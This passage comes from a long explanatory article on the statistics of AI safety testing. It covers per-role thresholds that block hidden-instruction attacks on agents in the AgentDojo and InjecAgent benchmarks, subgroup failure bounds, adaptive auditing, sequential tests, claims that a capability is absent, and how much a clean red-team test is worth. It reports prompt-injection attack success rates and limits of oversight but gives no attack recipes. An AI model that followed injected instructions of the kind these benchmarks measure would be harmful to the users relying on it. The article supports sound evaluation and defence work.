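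Because the denominator is fixed, a 1% limit on the violation rate still permits a fifth of the allowed fields to be violations if the system allows only 5% of a role's fields.

The experiments replayed recorded runs of six language models on two benchmarks of hidden-instruction attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Targets made up about 12% of the fields, so a 1% limit on the violation rate across all fields could allow a rate of about 8% among targets. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and a 10% limit on the average rate, 10.5% of target fields were violations. On InjecAgent, with GPT-4o mini, the overall rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked target field. With separate thresholds for each role, the measured target rate was zero in both cases.

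This protection blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields in the six-model comparison. Attacks succeeded in 39.7% of attacked runs with no defence and in none with role thresholds. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the system replaced blocked values with trusted ones, and to 9.9% when it rejected the whole call. A simpler defence with a fixed threshold let 2.1% of attacks through and completed 32.3% of tasks when it replaced blocked values.

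The main experiments use the version of the method that controls the violation rate on average over calibration samples. The high-probability version needs more data. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 target fields per model, and even if none of 145 fields has a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 2.0%.

Credentials are rarer still. Rahman and colleagues had about 91 credential fields across all six models, enough to certify a limit of about 3%, but a 1% limit at 95% confidence requires about 300. They therefore pool credentials with targets and commands, and state that the certificate doesn't apply to credentials alone. For GPT-4o, the pool had roughly 500 calibration fields, including between 8 and 22 credentials. Because credentials made up only around 3% of the pool, they could have a violation rate of about a third while the whole pool stayed within its 1% limit.

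## Can groups that nobody listed in advance be covered?

A random test can miss a group of cases completely. If a group makes up a fraction ε of all cases, a sample of n cases contains none of its members with probability (1 − ε)^n. With the chatbot's 6,000 prompts, that probability is about 5% for a group with 0.05% of the traffic and about 55% for one with 0.01%. The chatbot could fail on every prompt in the smaller group, and the testers would probably see no sign of it. (Traffic here means the mix in the test, with equal shares for the ten languages.)

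The smallest possible group is a single prompt. Most long prompts are unique, so each has a share of practically zero and almost certainly won't appear in the sample. A bound for every possible input would have to cover prompts about which the test gives no information.

### The impossibility result

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. These ranges could be right for 95% of patients on average but wrong for every patient under 25. Patients would prefer a range that is right with 95% probability given their own age, history and symptoms.

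Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every individual input for every distribution. Any method with that guarantee must return ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. The exceptions are inputs that recur, such as a one-word greeting to a chatbot, because testers can sample them repeatedly.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A trivial way to meet it is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if the 0.5% of patients with wrong ranges all belong to one group with a 10% share, they make up only 5% of that group. The main theorem shows that, when inputs never recur, no method can make the ranges essentially narrower on average than this one does.

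A finite sample can't show whether outcomes vary randomly among similar patients or follow exactly from fine details of each patient. If they follow from the details, those details define a group of all the patients with wrong ranges, and a guarantee for every group has to allow for that one. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about classifiers in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, since anyone could call an imperfect classifier unfair to the people it misclassified. Likewise, the prompts on which a chatbot fails form a group with a failure rate of 100%.

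*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals for the probability of one of two outcomes, such as pass or fail, at a given input. The intervals only have to contain the true probability 95% of the time on average over inputs. Even so, when inputs never recur, no amount of data can bring their average length below a certain minimum. This minimum is 95 percentage points if the true probability of failure is 50% at every input, 75 points if it is 10%, and one point if it is 0.1%, so the problem is much less severe when failures are rare.

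Later researchers have mostly pursued weaker conditional guarantees, sometimes with extra assumptions about the data, according to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025).

### A bound for every group above a given size

The trivial method is useful for safety tests because a system that is fit for release rarely fails. Take any group G with a share of at least ε. The failures in G are some of the system's failures, so

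R ≥ ε × (failure rate in G).

If p is an upper confidence bound on R, it follows with the same confidence that

failure rate in G ≤ p/ε.

For the chatbot, p is 0.197%. The table shows the resulting limits, along with those for a test of 6,000 prompts with no failures.

| Share of the group, at least | Limit after 6 failures | Limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.99% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.50% |
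| 5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 5.0% |

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no group with at least 5% of the traffic has a failure rate above 3.9%. If the test had found no failures, the limit would have been just under 1%, which would meet the release rule for all such groups.

These limits all follow from the single statement that R is at most p, so they all hold at once without any correction for the number of groups. Someone can even choose the group after reading the results. If a journalist later reports that the chatbot treats teenagers badly, the limit applies to teenagers too, provided they account for enough of the traffic. This is true even if nobody recorded which test prompts came from teenagers.

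The limit is high because all the failures could be in one group. Without restrictions on the groups, it can't be any lower. If 0.197% of all cases are failures, there is a group with a 5% share that contains them all, and its failure rate is 3.9%. For pass/fail scores, this is also the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases. For a group that the testers listed, a direct test usually gives a much tighter bound. A language with no failures in 600 prompts has a 95% bound of 0.50%, while p/ε gives 2.0%.

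### Restricting the groups

Most groups with a 5% share are arbitrary collections of prompts that nobody would name. A developer can get a tighter limit by considering only groups that have a simple description. Suppose the testers tag every prompt with 20 yes/no features, such as "mentions medicine" or "contains code", and consider every group defined by the values of two features, which gives 760 groups. As with the ten languages, the developer can compute an ordinary 95% bound for each group and report the largest as a limit on all of them.

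Suppose each group contains at least 300 test prompts, and the largest bound comes from a group with two failures in 300. That bound is 2.1%. If all six failures had fallen in that group, it would have been 3.9%, the same as p/ε. As the collection of groups grows, it is more likely that one of them contains most of the failures by chance, so the advantage over p/ε shrinks.

Statisticians measure the richness of a collection of groups by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can split in every possible way. For example, straight lines can split three points in a plane in every way, but never four, so groups on one side of a line have a VC dimension of 3. Barber and colleagues show, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, that restricting the groups gains nothing if they can still split almost every set of 2n + 2 cases in every way. The restriction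 helps if the VC dimension is well below εn/(ln n)². For 6,000 cases and a 5% share, this threshold is about 4. That figure is only a rough guide because the theorem includes an unspecified constant, but it suggests that a test of this size can cover only quite simple groups this way.

### A separate bound for each group

If a developer publishes bounds for thousands of overlapping groups, dividing δ equally among them makes the bounds looser than necessary, because the groups' results are closely related. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap, a resampling method, to estimate how large the correction for covering many groups has to be.

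1. Draw n cases from the test sample with replacement.
2. For each group, compare the average loss in this new sample with the average in the original, and scale the difference so that tiny groups don't dominate.
3. Record the largest scaled difference over all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences don't exceed.

This value determines the margin for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups. In one example, the audited prediction intervals were right about 90% of the time overall. The input was a number between 0 and 5, and the groups were 1,275 overlapping ranges of that input. The audit showed with 95% confidence that the prediction intervals were right at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1.

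The guarantee is asymptotic. For bounded losses and a collection of groups with finite VC dimension, the probability that all the bounds hold approaches the stated confidence as the sample grows. In Cherian and Candès's simulations, bounds with a stated confidence of 90% all held in only 81% to 87% of trials with 100 to 400 cases. With 1,600 cases they all held in 88% to 91% of trials, which is consistent with 90% given that each setting had 200 trials. The shortfall in small samples is large enough to matter for a release rule, though Cherian and Candès call it minimal. They argue that a method with a finite-sample guarantee would have to be conservative.

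Rare failures cause a worse problem. If no test case fails, no resample contains a failure, so the bootstrap gives a margin of zero, as the normal approximation does. Even with the chatbot's six failures, the margin would depend on how often each resample happened to include those six prompts. The method is better suited to error rates of several percent or more.

The method can also flag groups that perform badly, with a looser error limit because a false alarm does less harm than a false certificate. Cherian and Candès applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was at least five percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. A developer could use such flags to decide which groups to list in the next test.

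### Groups defined by chosen attributes

In Li, Namkoong and Xia's *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, the developer chooses attributes Z, such as age and race, and the evaluation covers every sufficiently large group that Z can define. Continuous attributes don't have to be divided into categories. Let μ(Z) be the average loss among cases with attributes Z. The worst group consists of the cases where μ(Z) is highest, so its average loss is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of μ(Z).

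The worst group's failure rate depends heavily on which attributes Z includes. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rates equaled the observed ones. If language is the only attribute, the worst group with a 5% share has a failure rate of 0.33%, the rate of the worst language. If Z includes everything about a case, even its result, the worst group with a 5% share contains every failure, so its rate is 0.1%/5% = 2%.

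Testers can observe the loss on each case, but not μ(Z). Li and colleagues therefore train a model on half of the test sample to predict the loss from Z, and compute the CVaR of its predictions on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two results. If the model misses a group with high losses, the estimate is too low.

They prove finite-sample limits on the error of this estimate, but a developer can't calculate these limits because they contain an unspecified constant and the unknown error of the best available predictor. The limits would also be very wide. With 3,000 cases in each half, a 5% share and 95% confidence, the sampling terms in the first theorem add up to about 1.5 even if the constant is 1 and the best predictor is perfect, while the largest possible loss is 1. The method can help a developer compare models, but it doesn't give a usable certificate at this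 sample size.

A simpler option is to find the groups with one part of the data and test them with the rest. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models*, do this for a system that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. They cluster questions by how uncertain the fast model is, then use separate data to set a threshold for each cluster. The clusters are fixed before the second step, so the developer can treat them like named groups. (The experiments use a normal approximation for the bounds, but an exact bound would work too.)

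The certificate then covers only the groups that the first step found, and each gets fewer test cases. If the chatbot's testers used half of their prompts for the search, a group with a 5% share would have about 150 prompts left for testing. The 95% bound on its failure rate would be 2.0% even with no failures.

### Why searching for the worst group is hard

Checking one attribute at a time isn't enough. Kearns and colleagues imagine a classifier that approves all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the approval rate is still 50% for men, for women, for black people and for white people.

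Each added yes/no attribute doubles the number of ways to choose which attributes a group's members must have, so 30 attributes give more than a billion combinations. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computing time. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find an unfair group in polynomial time, even among groups defined by simple combinations of attributes. Their proofs concern differences in approval rates, but the same mathematics applies to differences in failure rates.

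Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, show that the problem can stay hard when the attributes follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They consider groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes being above some cut-off. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell whether any such group is treated unfairly.

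They do give an efficient approximate method for groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. This adds little for failure rates, because each of these groups contains half of all cases, so the p/ε bound already limits their failure rates to 2p, or 0.39% for the chatbot, without any search.

These results are about the worst case, but in practice ordinary learning methods often find bad groups. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfair groups across 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. But a bad group may still exist when such a search finds nothing.

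### Adaptive auditing

Testers often choose their next case after seeing how the system did on the previous ones, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Fixed-sample bounds aren't valid for this kind of testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents statistical tests that remain valid under it. The paper defines a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a fraction ε of cases and has an average score below a threshold q. In each round, the auditor picks a group using the results so far, draws a random case from it and scores the system's answer.

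The audit tests two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system is not robust.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor will find a failure mode within a budget of m rounds, and that every group picked from then on will be a failure mode. Rejecting it means that the system passes the audit.

The evidence against each hypothesis is an e-process, a running measure whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whenever the auditor decides to stop. The gambler's wealth in the betting bound is an example. Suppose q is 85%, and a gambler bets against the model's hypothesis as if the chosen group's accuracy were 70%. Each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 0.70/0.85 (about 0.82), and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.30/0.15 = 2. The average factor is exactly 1 if the group's true accuracy is 85%,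 and lower if the accuracy is higher.

If the hypothesis is true, the model is at least 85% accurate on every group the auditor may pick. The gambler therefore can't expect to gain, however cleverly the auditor uses earlier results. As in the betting bound, the auditor can reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Five wrong answers in a row would be enough, because they would raise the wealth to 32.

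Zhou and colleagues improve this bet by letting the gambler learn from earlier results which accuracy to bet on. They also let the gambler divide the initial wealth among bets that start in different rounds, because the auditor may need time to find a bad group.

### Why the auditor's hypothesis has to wait

To test the auditor's hypothesis, the gambler bets from round m onwards that the accuracy is above q. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before round m.

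Two auditors might pick the same sound groups in every round before round m. In round m, one finds a failure mode and keeps testing it, while the other never finds one. The auditor's hypothesis is true for the first and false for the second, but their results before round m have the same distribution. A test with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system in the first audit therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing it before round m in the second.

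The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error level. If a failure mode exists but the auditor doesn't find it, both hypotheses are false, and a pass does not count as an error under this method.

### The two main experiments

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether a system answered each question correctly. The threshold was 85%, and a failure mode had to include at least 5% of cases. Simulated accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the worst version of the system, 50% to 75% and 60% to 77% in two milder versions, and 92% to 96% in a version with no failure mode. The researchers ran each method 100 times with a budget of m = 40 and a maximum of 250 questions.

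The adaptive auditor trained a small neural network to predict from a question's text whether the system would get it wrong, and retrained it after every result. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the flawed systems. The adaptive auditor found the failure mode more often than they did, especially with both improvements to the bet. An auditor given the failure mode's location in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions.

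These failure modes were much larger than the 5% minimum, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. In the worst version, overall accuracy could be at most 75% even with perfect scores in the other subjects, so a plain random sample would also have revealed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how well the auditor finds a group close to the 5% minimum size.

The second experiment audited a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them in 88% of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. They ran each method 40 times with m = 40 and at most 400 comparisons.

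The adaptive auditor again detected the problem most often with the improved bet. It learned to sample the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). Only an auditor given the list of weak categories in advance needed fewer comparisons. The target was large here too, since the 11 weak categories made up 39% of all comparisons. A single category made up only 3.6%, too small to count as a failure mode by itself.

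### Does passing the audit show that a system is robust?

Rejecting the model's hypothesis is strong evidence even if the auditor is weak, because choosing groups poorly can only make a failure mode harder to detect. This holds only if the auditor draws cases at random from groups that are large enough. Picking the single question that looks hardest would break this rule, since a sound group can contain a few questions that the system always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditor writes the test cases or generates them with a language model, the failure mode may be rarer in real use than the 5% minimum.

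A pass is much weaker evidence. It rejects the hypothesis that *every* group picked from round m onwards is a failure mode, so strictly it shows only that at least one of those groups met the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues prove a stronger conclusion for an auditor that is certain to identify a failure mode eventually if one exists. As m grows without limit, the auditor's hypothesis becomes equivalent to "a failure mode exists", and a pass then shows that the system is robust. They point out that many learning methods have this property in the long run. But this result doesn't establish whether 40 rounds are enough, or 40,000. No single budget can be enough for every system, because a failure mode can have such an irregular shape that the auditor needs an enormous number of cases to recognise it. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness after an audit by a weak auditor,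 and they leave measuring auditors' strength to future work.

One way to measure an auditor's ability to find faults would be to plant known faults of various sizes in a system and count how many the auditor finds. An auditor who misses most planted faults with a 5% share provides little reassurance when they find no real ones. Finding most of the planted faults would be encouraging, though real faults may be harder to find.

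These experiments also needed few cases because the threshold was lenient. After round m, each correct answer can multiply the wealth by at most 1/q. At a threshold of 85%, 19 correct answers in a row can be enough to pass. At 99%, which corresponds to the chatbot's 1% limit, passing takes at least 299 correct answers.

The p/ε bound holds even if nobody can find the bad group, but it is useful only when failures are rare overall. To guarantee 85% accuracy in every group with a 5% share, it needs an overall failure rate of at most 15% × 5% = 0.75%. A system that fails on 5% of cases in every group can't meet that limit, although it has no failure mode. An adaptive audit can at least look for one in such a system. For a system like the chatbot, with an observed failure rate of 0.1%, the developer should base the claim about unlisted groups on the random sample. An adaptive audit is still worth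 running before release, because it can expose a bad group with few cases in the random sample. The developer can then add that group to the list and test it with fresh prompts.

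## How many tests does a release decision need?

The chatbot missed its release rule because one language had two failures, and a 1% limit with 600 prompts allows at most one. Testers can set this kind of pass mark before they draw any prompts. They choose the number of failures k they will allow, then find the smallest number of prompts n at which a system with a failure rate of exactly α would have k or fewer failures with probability at most δ. The table gives these test sizes for a single group at 95% confidence.

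| Failures allowed | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% | Limit 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | 77,535 |

A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many cases. At the 1% limit, allowing one failure requires 174 more cases than allowing none, and allowing three requires 145 more than allowing two.

The testers have to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose they instead plan for 299 prompts with no failures, and extend the test to the next row whenever they see too many failures. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass at one of the four sizes 10.7% of the time, more than twice the permitted 5%.

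### The risk of refusing a safe system

The error level δ limits the chance of passing an unsafe system, but a test can also refuse a safe one. Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.1% in every language, ten times below the limit. (Such a system would produce six failures in 6,000 prompts on average, which is what the testers saw.) The probability that one language has at most one failure is

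0.999^600 + 600 × 0.001 × 0.999^599 = 87.8%,

and the probability that all ten do is 0.878^10, or about 27%. The test therefore refuses this very good system nearly three times in four. If the developer wants ten separate bounds that hold at once, every language needs a clean run, and the chance of that is 0.999^6000, or 0.25%.

A larger test helps only if it also allows more failures. The next table shows how often all ten languages would pass at a true failure rate of 0.1%. The corrected columns are for ten separate claims, each at 99.5% confidence.

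| Failures allowed per language | Prompts per language | All ten pass | Prompts per language, corrected | All ten pass, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 528 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 473 | 42% | 740 | 16% |
| 2 | 628 | 77% | 924 | 50% |
| 3 | 773 | 92% | 1,094 | 77% |
| 4 | 913 | 98% | 1,256 | 91% |

The testers used 600 prompts per language, which allows one failure, just as 473 does, but gives the system 127 more chances per language to fail. With 28 more prompts per language, they could have allowed two failures and passed the good system 77% of the time. To pass it at least nine times in ten, they need 773 prompts per language (7,730 in all), or 1,256 (12,560 in all) with the correction.

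These figures depend heavily on the system's true failure rate. With 773 prompts per language, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.2% in every language passes 48% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes 0.04% of the time. For the second chatbot to pass 90% of the time, the test would need more than 4,000 prompts per language. A developer who can't run that many needs a system with a failure rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing.

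After a test blocks a release, the developer may want to repeat it on fresh prompts without changing anything else. An unsafe system then gets a second chance of up to 5% to pass, which raises its chance of passing at least one of the two tests to as much as 9.75%. A developer who expects to retest can run each test at 2.5% from the start.

### Stopping early with a likelihood ratio

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets testers stop as soon as they have enough evidence. They choose two failure rates in advance, such as the 1% limit and the 0.1% they expect from a good system. After each prompt, they calculate how many times more likely the results so far are at a 0.1% failure rate than at 1%. A pass multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. For example, they could approve a language when its ratio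 reaches 20 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/100.

The ratio equals the gambler's wealth in the betting bound, with a constant stake of about 0.91 against a rate of 1%. If a language's true rate is 1% or more, its ratio therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same argument in reverse gives at most a 1% chance that the ratio ever falls to 1/100.

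A run with no failures reaches 20 after 332 prompts, slightly more than the 299 a fixed test needs, and each failure adds about 255 prompts. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a language passes after 332 prompts with no failures about 72% of the time, and it needs about 440 prompts on average. The system passes in all ten languages about 96% of the time. A fixed test with 773 prompts passes the same system less often and uses about 75% more prompts.

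The saving depends on the true failure rate. A language with a failure rate of exactly 1% takes roughly 350 prompts on average and is usually refused. Near 0.4%, the effects of passed and failed prompts on the ratio balance out, and the average is close to 800 prompts. Testers can set a maximum number of prompts and refuse any language that hasn't passed by then, because this only makes it harder for an unsafe system to pass.

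### Claims that a capability is absent

Evaluators face the same problem when they want to show that a model *can't* do something dangerous. One success shows that it can. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test for the claim that it can't. The evaluator sets a threshold for the model's success rate and checks whether the trials rule out a rate at or above it. This is the same test as for failure rates, with each success at the dangerous task counted as a failure.

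If a model fails at a task in all of ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. Evaluators can use exact tests for a fixed number of trials, or a version of Wald's test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. There are also corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. Applying these methods to published data showed that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

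For tasks with several steps, the number of tests needed also depends on what happens after a failed step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an example of a task with four milestones, where an agent fails all ten tests run from a prepared state at each milestone. In real use, the agent can keep trying. If every failure sends it back to the start, these 40 results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim only for up to 10 attempts.

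An agent that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row. The highest success rate per milestone compatible with 40 failures at this confidence level is about 8.8%. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 6 in 100,000. A campaign of 169 attempts has 166 places where such a run could end, so the probability that it contains one is about 1%.

Testing whole campaigns directly would take 368 campaigns without a success, compared with 40 tests using milestones. But the calculation assumes that the agent never does better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared state, which the 40 tests don't check. An agent that learned something useful in the first three steps could do better at the fourth than it did in testing.

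### What a clean red-team test is worth

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur examines how far a red-team test with no harmful outputs should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, p and half of p. After n clean prompts, the odds of the higher rate against the lower one are multiplied by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n.

It takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 to cut them to a tenth. The 299 clean prompts needed to certify a 1% limit at 95% confidence cut these odds by a factor of only about 4.5, because a clean result is somewhat unlikely at either rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would pass all 299 prompts 5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate would pass them all 22% of the time.

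The evidence needed for a release decision depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator considers the first error 100 times as bad and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean test result must then cut those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

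Kaur compares these requirements with eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all of them 59% of the time. For a harm rate p below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response would not halve the odds that the rate is p rather than half of p. Comparing p with zero instead would lower this threshold only by a factor of two.

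Comparing two models takes more data than certifying one. Testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. With the eight suites, that chance ranges from 15% to 59%. A developer can therefore have enough data to show that a model is within a 1% limit but too little to show that it is safer than the previous one.

Kaur finds that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure, and gives a ratio of 1.4 to 1 for 520 prompts at a 1% rate. But this example doesn't show that a clean test could outweigh evidence of danger, because both results are evidence for the lower rate. At 1%, testers would expect about five failures, so seeing only one makes the higher rate less likely. A clean test divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, and a test with one failure divides them by about 7.

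Kaur counts a whole campaign by expert red-teamers as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the model's earlier answers. A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the method usually succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones. With success rates of 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the same method on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the result.

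### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of three limits what testing alone can show in practice. To show that a flight-control system fails at most once in a billion hours, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that tests could not establish such low failure rates for software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe the problem as still unsolved almost 30 years later.

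Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. After a fatal crash, the company would probably redesign the car and could no longer rely on the old miles.

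Bayesians reply that engineers know something about a car's safety before road tests begin. For example, the car may have a simple emergency-braking system that they can check by conventional methods. Their confidence in that system can count as evidence, so less road testing is needed. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on these priors.

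Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, require only one main belief, that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal g with probability θ. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. After a test with no failures, that prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest just above the limit α. To reach a probability c that the rate is within the limit, the number of failure-free miles has to be about

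n = ln( c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ) / (α − g).

Zhao and colleagues set α at the human fatality rate and the goal g a hundred times lower. If the prior confidence θ that the car meets the goal is 90%, 69 million miles without a death are enough for a final probability of 95%. If θ is 10%, it takes 476 million miles, far more than the 275 million in the classical calculation. If θ is near 50%, the formula gives about the same number as the classical calculation.

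Unlike a classical 95% bound, the result is a probability that this particular car is within the limit. But this probability depends heavily on the prior belief, θ. If θ is already 95%, the formula requires no miles. If engineers claim 90% confidence when 50% would have been justified, their 69 million miles support a final probability of only 68%, and a failure-free test will not reveal the mistake.

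No amount of testing can support a limit below the goal g, because the stated belief gives no reason to trust any lower rate. The saving is also modest compared with the amount of testing that very low limits require. For an AI system with a 0.01% limit, a goal a hundred times lower, and 90% prior confidence in that goal, the requirement falls from 29,956 clean cases to about 7,500. A limit of one in a billion would still take hundreds of millions of clean cases.

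For an AI system, justifying the 90% is the main obstacle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems, by asking what share of those that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults. They point out that engineers can't yet prove the design of machine-learning components correct, so the confidence would have to come mostly from simpler safety systems around them. A chatbot's developer could perhaps make this argument for a filter that blocks a fixed list of actions. It is much harder to make for a filter that is itself a neural network. (Importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often and corrects for it, can reduce the number of tests without a prior belief.)

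### What evaluators report in practice

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond what a benchmark measures. An exact confidence interval is the better choice for rare failures.

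According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft also separates variation due to the randomness of a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test questions. Princeton asks NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well. NIST's companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent, and a release decision needs the latter.

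In early December 2026, NIST listed no final version of AI 800-2 among its updates. The newest item was another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which was open for comment until February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

 

Shared international guidance doesn't set a pass rule for safety tests either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to choose a number of test items that balances statistical power against cost. The document doesn't cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results, and a pass rule would involve both.

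Developers' reports often lack the numbers needed to compute a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how strongly related the test cases were.

One of the nine documents is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. It reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, a share with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is what users experience. Nine documents, at least one of them three years old, are weak evidence about the newest system cards.

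Kaur recommends that developers publish the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide on deployment. For the chatbot, the core of such a plan would be to draw 773 random prompts in each language and release only if no language has more than three failures.

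## Can very rare failures be bounded with fewer tests?

An ordinary safety test can't detect a failure rate of one in a million. A chatbot with that rate would pass all 3,000 random prompts 99.7% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would then be 0.1%. Over ten million user queries, this chatbot would fail about ten times, but the clean test can't distinguish it from one that would fail nearly 10,000 times. Certifying a one-in-a-million limit directly takes about three million clean cases.

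OpenAI has tested directly on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted misbehaviour with an automatic grader. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. But by the rule of three, even 100,000 replies with no failures leave an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, which would allow up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion daily queries.

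A larger sample doesn't fix every error either. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments.

Researchers have tried to learn about rare failures with fewer tests by concentrating on failure-prone cases, extrapolating from near-failures, and sampling many answers to one prompt. These methods can give good estimates, but so far none replaces the three million clean cases without further assumptions.

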